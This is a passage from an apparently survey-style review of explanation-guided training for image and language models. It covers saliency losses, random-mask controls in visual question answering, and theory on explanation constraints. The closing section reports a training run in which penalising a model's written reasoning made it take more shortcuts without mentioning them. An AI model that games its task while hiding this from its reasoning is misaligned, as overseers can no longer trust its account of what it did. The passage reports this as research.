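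Small differences between similar methods are not stable across studies. In the original RES paper, RES had a much higher IoU than GRADIA on the task of telling men from women. In the survey, which used the same task, the two are level.

Gao and colleagues also compared five methods on three text datasets. Every system uses BERT, and all five methods have a component that picks out a rationale. The largest gain is on the film reviews, where the ERASER pipeline reaches 0.826 and the baseline with the same architecture reaches 0.622. But that baseline is very weak, since even the linear model of Zaidan and colleagues reached 88.5% without rationales on reviews from the same collection. The test set also has only 200 reviews.

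On the larger datasets, the baselines are more reasonable and the gains are smaller. Carton and colleagues' method raises accuracy from 0.627 to 0.647 on MultiRC and from 0.872 to 0.893 on FEVER. Overlap with human rationales rises far more, from 0.036 to 0.707 on FEVER. Expred has the highest accuracy on FEVER (0.903), although the survey's text gives first place to FRESH, which scored 0.862.

### Fewer candidate models

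*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical explanation of why guidance can improve accuracy even when the training examples are already labelled. A network that trains on few examples may fit coincidences in them. An explanation constraint rules out some candidate models, so fewer remain that can fit the training data by luck.

Let $H$ be the set of all models that training could produce, and $H_\tau$ the subset that violates the constraint by at most $\tau$ on average. The theory measures the size of a set by its Rademacher complexity $R_n$, which says how well the best model in the set can fit random labels on $n$ examples. Suppose that $h$ has the lowest training error among the models that meet the constraint on $k$ annotated examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

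$$\text{err}(h) \;\le\; \text{err}\big(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}\big) + 2R_n\big(H_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}\big) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}$ is the best model that meets a slightly stricter constraint. The margin $\varepsilon_k$ accounts for people having checked only $k$ examples, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. Without a constraint, the bound has nearly the same form but uses the best model in all of $H$ and the complexity of all of $H$.

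A constraint therefore lowers the complexity term but may raise the first term. If the annotators are wrong, or $\tau$ is too small, the constraint excludes every good model, and more data cannot bring the error down. $R_n$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with many labels the constraint can lower the complexity term only a little.

For linear models with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, Pukdee and colleagues calculate the saving. If the constraint fixes the direction of the gradient to within an angle $\tau$, the usual bound on complexity shrinks by the factor

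$$p\,\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad p = \text{erf}\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

With 100 features and an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), $p$ is 0.95 and the factor is 0.21. Without the constraint, one would need about 22 times as many labels to get an equally small complexity term. But knowing the gradient's direction this well is almost the same as knowing the answer, and a mask gives much less information. In the same setting, marking 75 of the 100 features as irrelevant halves the complexity term, as would using four times as many labels.

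The result is less encouraging for networks with one hidden layer, where the constraint improves the bound only when it holds the gradient within $2B/3m$ of its target. Here $m$ is the number of hidden units and $B$ is the limit on their total output weight. For 100 units and a weight limit of 10, that is 0.067. The analysis gives only upper bounds, so a looser constraint might still help in practice.

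Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea with a procedure that alternates between two models. A teacher stays close to the current student's predictions on unlabelled data while it satisfies the constraint. The student then learns from the real labels and from the teacher's predictions. On YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, the constraints came from crude rules, such as checking for the word "delicious". Averaged over 40 runs, the procedure beat the alternatives for most of the label counts tested. In an artificial task with a two-layer network, its advantage was clearest when labels were scarce. With enough labels, the same self-training without explanations did equally well.

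This agrees with the results of RES, which helped most with 10 or 20 training images. Similarly, in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), guided networks consistently beat unguided ones when they had only three or five examples of each class. The best weight for the explanation loss was 0.10 on all three datasets. Both 0.05 and 1.0 did worse, which is consistent with the idea that a constraint can be too loose or too tight.

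### When a shortcut breaks

The theorem assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. It therefore explains the gains from small datasets but not those on Decoy MNIST, where 60,000 labels did not help.

The grey square's link to the label isn't a coincidence, so extra labels from the same source never penalize a network for using it, but a mask does. If the shortcut holds in only 95% of the training images, the labels on the other 5% also penalize the network, whether the training set has 100 images or 100,000. Guidance should then matter less, as it did for GALS on Waterbirds when 5% of the training birds appeared on the wrong background.

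Neither reason for a gain applies when the test set is ordinary and training data is plentiful, as in several medical studies. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), guided and ordinary networks detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with about the same validation accuracy. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, the precision of one vision transformer even fell to 0.561 at maximum guidance strength.

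### Language models on unfamiliar text

Real changes in data are usually more complex than a scrambled square. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, BigBird, on one dataset and tested it on others. For sentiment, they trained it on short film-review snippets (SST) and tested it on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and full-length film reviews. For inference, they trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MultiNLI. They combined three explainers with six explanation losses. The table shows a selection of the results, with accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, averaged over three runs.

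| Guidance | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, order only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention weights, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
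| Learned explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

All these models score within half a point of each other on SST but differ by more than 20 points on the long reviews, so a developer who tests only on familiar data can't tell a helpful method from a harmful one. The best choice of loss also depends on the task. The "order only" loss, which requires only that marked words rank above unmarked ones, was the best of the 18 combinations on MultiNLI but hurt performance on the long reviews.

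Joshi and colleagues also tested models on contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a text that change its meaning and usually its label. A review counts as correct only if the model labels the original and all edited versions correctly. Models trained without guidance did this for 73.9% of the film reviews, and those guided with input × gradient and absolute error did it for 81.5%. Results were mixed on artificial sentences that test single skills, such as handling negation or typos.

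The gains on MultiNLI are somewhat suspect because the baseline's F1 was only 46. In experiments by Stacey and colleagues, an ordinary BERT trained on SNLI reached 72% accuracy on MultiNLI. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but a baseline this low could be improved a lot by changes that have little to do with explanations.

The sentiment results are also noisy. On the long reviews, the unguided model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across the three runs. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) repeated the sentiment experiment with the same kind of model and the absolute-error loss, but with 15 runs. It reports F1, which should be close to accuracy on these datasets. Guidance on input × gradient improved the score on the long reviews by 0.1 points (from 91.0 to 91.1), compared with 5.7 points in ER-TEST. Guidance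 on attention weights improved it by 2.1 points, compared with 6.3 in ER-TEST, and gained less than a point on each of the other unfamiliar datasets.

Part of this smaller gain came from avoiding bad runs. With guided attention, the standard deviation on the long reviews fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. This helps someone who can train only once, but it is not the same as improving a typical model. When Ferreira and colleagues forced the explanation loss for input × gradient close to its minimum, F1 on the long reviews dropped to 75.8 because the constraint was tight enough to exclude the good models.

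Kamp and colleagues tested attention supervision more widely, on 14 versions of text tasks with four language models. It raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as many as would be expected by chance. The best result again came when the data changed. BERT had to recognise arguments on topics such as the minimum wage, and its F1 rose by 14% when the test topics were new and by 1% when they were familiar. The other three models did not benefit consistently on new topics. Attention supervision can therefore help when the data shifts, but it is hard to predict which model will benefit.

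### A word list or a mark on every example

Joshi and colleagues also compared levels of guidance directly. They marked every word in general lists of sentiment words, instead of the words that annotators highlighted in each snippet. With input × gradient and absolute error, the word lists gave 95.8% accuracy on the long reviews, against 95.5% with individual marks, and 83.5% against 81.5% on the contrast sets. The lists may transfer so well because they are not tied to the snippets. They did worse on the artificial sentences, where only one of the models guided by word lists failed less often than the unguided one.

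Annotating only a few examples was sometimes enough too. Joshi and colleagues annotated the 5% of snippets for which the unguided model's highest importance scores were lowest, and reached 96.5% accuracy on the long reviews. Annotating 15% or 50% mostly gave worse results than annotating 5%. Each percentage had only three runs, and the main result changed with 15 runs, so this difference is better read as noise than as a reason to annotate less.

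The next experiment compared spending an annotator's time on explanations with spending it on more labels. Crowd workers needed 141 seconds to label a snippet and 110 seconds to highlight the reasons for a label they were given. Starting from 1,000 labelled snippets, half an hour of highlighting (16 snippets) improved accuracy on unfamiliar reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 snippets). With 48 hours, labels improved accuracy more than explanations did. The pass rate on the contrast sets rose from 71.8% to 77.1% with the extra labels and to 73.4% with the extra explanations. The theory predicts this pattern, but the effect is surprisingly large for 16 highlighted snippets and needs a repeat with more runs.

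### Harder shortcuts

Most of the clear successes involve a known shortcut that someone could outline and that was removed from the test data. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports tests on Spawrious, a benchmark in which each class's backgrounds change between training and test. Some of the explanation-guided methods scored below ordinary training, especially on the more complicated tasks, and their networks often depended more on the background than unguided ones did.

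## Whether training changes the network's reasons or only its explanation

Some guided networks on Spawrious depended more on the background than unguided ones did, although guidance is meant to reduce that dependence. This can happen because an explanation loss measures the saliency map, which can change without a matching change in what the network relies on.

Suppose an image contains a real feature $b$ and a shortcut $s$, both equal to 1 in training, and an ordinary network outputs $b + s$. A penalty on the gradient for $s$ could lead to either of these networks:

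$$f_1 = 1.8\,b + 0.2\,s, \qquad f_2 = b + h(s)$$

Here $h$ is flat at 1 around $s = 1$ and flat at −1 around $s = -1$. Both networks still output 2 on the training image. The gradient with respect to $s$ is 0.2 in $f_1$ and 0 in $f_2$, so the explanation loss favours $f_2$. But if the shortcut $s$ flips to −1, the output of $f_1$ falls only to 1.6, while that of $f_2$ falls to 0. Training has therefore changed the reasons of $f_1$, but it has changed only the explanation of $f_2$, which still depends heavily on the shortcut.

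This example works because gradients can miss an input's influence where a function is flat, but the problem is more general. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) altered saliency maps with little change in predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did the same with attention weights.

Better accuracy does not establish that training changed the network's reasons either. An added loss term makes it harder for a network to fit its training data closely, which can improve accuracy on new data regardless of what the masks show.

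### Telling the cases apart

One check is to compute the map with an explainer that the training did not use. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty lowered the "wrong reason" score from 23.1% to 0 when measured with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME. Much of the remaining LIME score probably comes from errors in LIME, because these networks were as accurate on the test images as networks trained without the grey squares. On the skin images, where no method improved accuracy, CDEP sharply lowered the Grad-CAM score but raised the LIME score from 63.6% to 67.4%. A second explainer can therefore give reason to doubt an improved map, but it can't show by itself which map is right.

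Changing the input tests reliance more directly. Ying and colleagues trained one version of their question-answering network with only a penalty on saliency in the boxes that people considered unimportant. Accuracy on shifted questions rose from 36.8% to 38.9%. But the network's average confidence when shown only unimportant boxes also rose, from 55.2% to 71.4%, although it should have fallen. Adding unimportant boxes to the important ones left the answer unchanged slightly less often (in 76.3% of cases, down from 77.9%). By these measures, the penalty improved accuracy without making the network rely less on the penalised boxes. Images with hidden boxes are unusual inputs, though, so the hiding itself may explain some of the extra confidence.

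Testing a network on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label shows whether the network still depends on the shortcut, but it gives less information about what the network uses instead. A network that no longer uses captions may now use the horse or the fence, and its score on photographs without captions will be the same either way if the fences are still there.

Control annotations test whether the content of the masks matters. The researcher keeps the loss, its strength and the training schedule, but replaces the masks with random or irrelevant ones. If accuracy rises just as much, the human marks did not cause the gain. Shuffling removed the benefit of Stacey and colleagues' attention targets and of Erion and colleagues' gene graph, but on Decoy MNIST, arbitrary masks helped CDEP almost as much as correct ones. This control needs no new annotation, and it has overturned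 at least one prominent result.

### Random regions that worked as well as human ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested two methods for visual question answering that had each improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points. The first, HINT, trains a network to rank image regions by importance as people do. The second, Wu and Mooney's self-critical reasoning (SCR), needs only a set of important regions. If the correct answer "yellow" depends more on a patch of wall than on the bananas, which are the important region, SCR penalises the difference. It also penalises the network if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

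Both methods started from UpDn, a network that computes attention weights over boxes from an object detector. Shrestha and colleagues first trained it normally for 40 epochs and then fine-tuned it with one of four kinds of guidance:

- **Human:** importance scores from people's attention maps for HINT, and from their written explanations for SCR.
- **Irrelevant:** one minus the human score, so a region with a score of 0.9 gets 0.1.
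- **Fixed random:** scores drawn once from between 0 and 1.
- **Changing random:** new random scores in every epoch, so that the guidance never favours the same regions for long.

The table gives accuracy in percent on two datasets, averaged over five runs. In VQA-CPv2, the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test, while in VQAv2 they stay the same. The yes-or-no and "other" columns break down the VQA-CPv2 test result by question type, and "other" excludes questions answered with a number.

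| Training | VQA-CPv2: training | VQA-CPv2: test | Yes-or-no | Other | VQAv2: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
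| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 |

The overall test results were almost identical across the kinds of guidance, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Pointing HINT at exactly the wrong regions reduced its gain of about 8 points by 0.2. HINT with human scores and HINT with any of the controls were also both right or both wrong on about 90 to 92% of questions, compared with 84% for HINT with human scores and the ordinary network.

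### Forgetting the usual answers

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation. In VQA-CPv2, most yes-or-no questions have the answer "no" in training and "yes" in the test, so a network that has learned to answer "no" without using the image does badly on the test. If 70% of the answers were "no" in training and 30% in the test, always answering "no" would score 30% on the test, while tossing a coin would score 50%. Anything that weakens this habit therefore improves the test score, even if the network still ignores the image.

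The results fit this account. Accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training questions fell by 8 to 14 points under every kind of guidance, and nearly all the test improvement came from yes-or-no questions. On VQAv2, where the old habits still help, accuracy fell by about 3 to 5 points. HINT brought small improvements on VQAv2 when the researchers fine-tuned on all the training data, but not when they used only the examples with human maps, as they did for VQA-CPv2.

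They then tried to get the same gain without any regions. Their "zero-out" loss trains the network toward the correct answers and, at the same time, toward a score of zero for every possible answer:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

where $P$ contains a score between 0 and 1 for each answer, $A$ the correct scores, and BCE is cross-entropy applied to each answer separately. For a correct answer with score $p$, the loss is $-\ln p - \lambda \ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the network loses by being more than 50% sure of anything, right or wrong. Fine-tuning on just 1% of the training examples with this loss raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about as high as HINT and SCR did. It also cost less accuracy on VQAv2, which fell to 62.6%.

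Training with HINT on human scores moved the saliency maps slightly in the intended direction but made no visible difference to overall accuracy. The rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones was 0.01 for the ordinary network, about 0.05 for HINT with random scores and 0.10 for HINT with human scores. Even after training on human scores, the region that mattered most to the network was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against judging such methods by example pictures, because it's easy to find some that support either conclusion.

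The study shows that the human regions did not cause the large gains on VQA-CPv2. The networks' reasons did change, since they clearly relied less on the usual answers, but they did not start relying on the evidence that people had marked.

Two parts of the argument are weaker. First, differences between question types cancelled out in the overall score. On "other" questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human guidance and 45.1% with random guidance, but random guidance did better on yes-or-no questions. Human marks may therefore have helped a little where the answer is harder to guess. Second, Shrestha and colleagues argue that a network that really used the right regions would do well in training too, without a drastic drop in accuracy. But giving up a shortcut that works in training can easily lower training accuracy, so the drop is suspicious only in combination with the controls.

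### Correct annotations that beat the controls

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS with this criticism in mind and repeated the random control. The table shows percent accuracy on shifted questions. The first three columns use UpDn, and the last uses LXMERT, a stronger, transformer-based model. For VQA-HAT, which supplied HINT's human maps, they tested only the "other" questions.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT | CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT |
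|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 | 73.8 |
| Hiding random boxes | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 | 73.5 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 | 74.6 |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 | 74.8 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 | 71.8 |

With random marks, VisFIS is worse than ordinary training in every column, so regularisation alone can't explain its gains. But random marks also do harm, because VisFIS trains the network to be unsure when it sees only "unimportant" boxes, and with random marks those boxes often contain the answer. The 10.5-point gap on CLEVR-XAI therefore includes this damage. Hiding random boxes is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the human marks and the other loss terms together contribute 4.7 points. HINT's ranking loss again has little effect on these tests, which supports Shrestha and colleagues' verdict on that method.

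VisFIS raised accuracy by seven points, but not by making the maps look more human, since their rank correlation with human importance fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Across all the networks that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, average agreement with people correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19).

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, attribute the poor results of HINT and similar methods to the data. These networks receive an image only as a list of detected objects. If the detector mislabels a cow as a dog, guidance toward that box teaches the network to answer "cow" from the features of a dog. In their GQA experiments, the detector found and correctly recognised all the necessary objects for only 30% of the training questions. Researchers also usually mark a box as relevant if it overlaps enough with the right part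 of the image. This gave 5.4 relevant boxes per question, compared with 2.6 when Reich and Schultz also checked what each box contained.

To separate these problems, they described every object by its name, attributes and position, and corrected or added missing objects in the training data. They didn't correct the test images, but reported results separately for questions whose objects the detector had recognised. The table shows how many points accuracy on these questions changed compared with a network trained on the same images without guidance. The answers to these questions follow a different distribution than in training.

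| Method | Original images | Corrected images, marks by position | Corrected images, marks by position and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning attention weights | −0.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +3.9 | +6.3 |

The last two columns work like a control because they use the same images and differ only in how precise the marks are. More precise marks helped all four methods, most of all VisFIS and attention-weight alignment. If the marks only added noise, their precision should hardly matter.

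This suggests why random regions did as well as human ones for HINT and SCR. If more than half the boxes marked as relevant are wrong, the human guidance is already closer to random. But this explanation has not held up on VQA-HAT, the human maps that HINT used. Reich and Schultz's corrections gave inconsistent results there, and networks that relied more on the relevant objects did not reliably answer better. They point out that the available image annotations for VQA-HAT cover only 80 kinds of object, against 1,702 in GQA, and that many questions need common sense as well as the right object. GQA's conditions are about as favourable as possible because its questions come from templates that refer directly to annotated objects.

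Experiments that reversed the instruction provide further evidence outside question answering. Rao and colleagues, and Petryk and colleagues, could each steer networks toward either the bird or the background without changing the images or training labels. General regularisation would not be expected to help both tasks, so the location of the guidance must have mattered, even if it only partly changed what the networks used.

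### Several explainers

Combining explainers in the loss makes it harder for a network to satisfy the loss by relying on something that one explainer misses. This helps only if the explainers miss different things, as input gradients and integrated gradients do. Input gradients and Grad-CAM both use derivatives at a single image, so both can miss $h(s)$ in the opening example.

An explainer that seems closer to the network's behaviour is also not always better for training. Ying and colleagues compared plain gradients with expected gradients and with several methods that hide boxes and measure the effect on the output. When the methods used similar amounts of computation, plain gradients gave the best accuracy. This may be because they are fast and exact for small changes, whereas some of the other methods could produce only rough estimates with that much computation.

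An explainer used in the loss is no longer an independent check, so it makes sense to keep another one out of training, ideally one that works differently. Petryk and colleagues did this when they trained on gradients and tested with RISE.

### Explainers that are faithful by construction

Some networks, such as the B-cos network, compute their explanation on the way to the answer, as the terms of the sum that forms the output. The guarantee is narrower than it sounds, because the weights in the sum depend on the whole image. Take a toy network of this general form with two inputs, the bird $x_1$ and the landscape $x_2$:

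$$f(x) = W(x)\,x, \qquad W(x) = (x_2,\; 0)$$

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the explanation attributes all of it to the bird. If the landscape changes to −1, the output becomes −1. The explanation describes the sum exactly, but the landscape determines the output's sign through the weights. This may partly explain why the B-cos network with the best maps in Rao and colleagues' experiments still often followed the background on Waterbirds, though nobody has shown this.

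Classifiers that receive only a selected passage offer a firmer guarantee that the prediction depends on that passage, though the selector's choice can still leak information about the rest of the text. Both designs need to be tested by changing the supposedly irrelevant part and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Direct interventions

For the horse photographs, a developer could paste the agency's caption onto pictures of cows and count how often the answer changes to "horse". If it never does, the caption alone is not enough to mislead the network, whatever the saliency map shows. The developer could also do the reverse by replacing the caption in horse pictures with a patch of grass.

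Such tests require a suspected shortcut and a realistic replacement for it. They can also miss a shortcut if another one supports the same answer. If either the caption or the fence is enough for "horse", removing just one changes nothing, so the developer has to remove both together. A test with crude masks may mainly measure how a network handles crude masks. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on shifted questions had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy on the important boxes alone, 0.16 with stability when unimportant boxes appeared, and 0.02 with uncertainty without the important boxes.

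Training can also use these interventions, as in VisFIS and Heo and colleagues' search for the worst change. This makes the map match the network's behaviour for the changes that training covers, so the test then needs a different kind of change. Shrestha and colleagues recommend artificial datasets in which the relevant region is known for every example. They also suggest tasks where the network must draw boxes around what a question describes, so that finding the right region is part of the answer.

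### Written explanations

Language models can explain themselves in words, and training on those words raises similar questions. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations, with and without written reasons for the ratings. On conversations rated by experts, real explanations reduced the mean squared error for naturalness from 0.0175 to 0.0117. Random words taken from the real explanations also beat no explanations, though by less, while random dictionary words gave little or no benefit on several test sets. Part of the gain therefore doesn't depend on coherent reasons, but words from real explanations still carry information about the task, unlike the random regions given to HINT. A penalty can also make explanations less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and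 Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning. As with training on saliency maps, training on written reasoning can improve the account of the reasons while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse. But a model writes its own reasoning and can leave a shortcut out, whereas an outside procedure computes a saliency map from the network, so the map changes only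 if the network's internal calculations do. A model may also need its written reasoning to solve a hard problem, in which case a penalty on the text can also change the answer.
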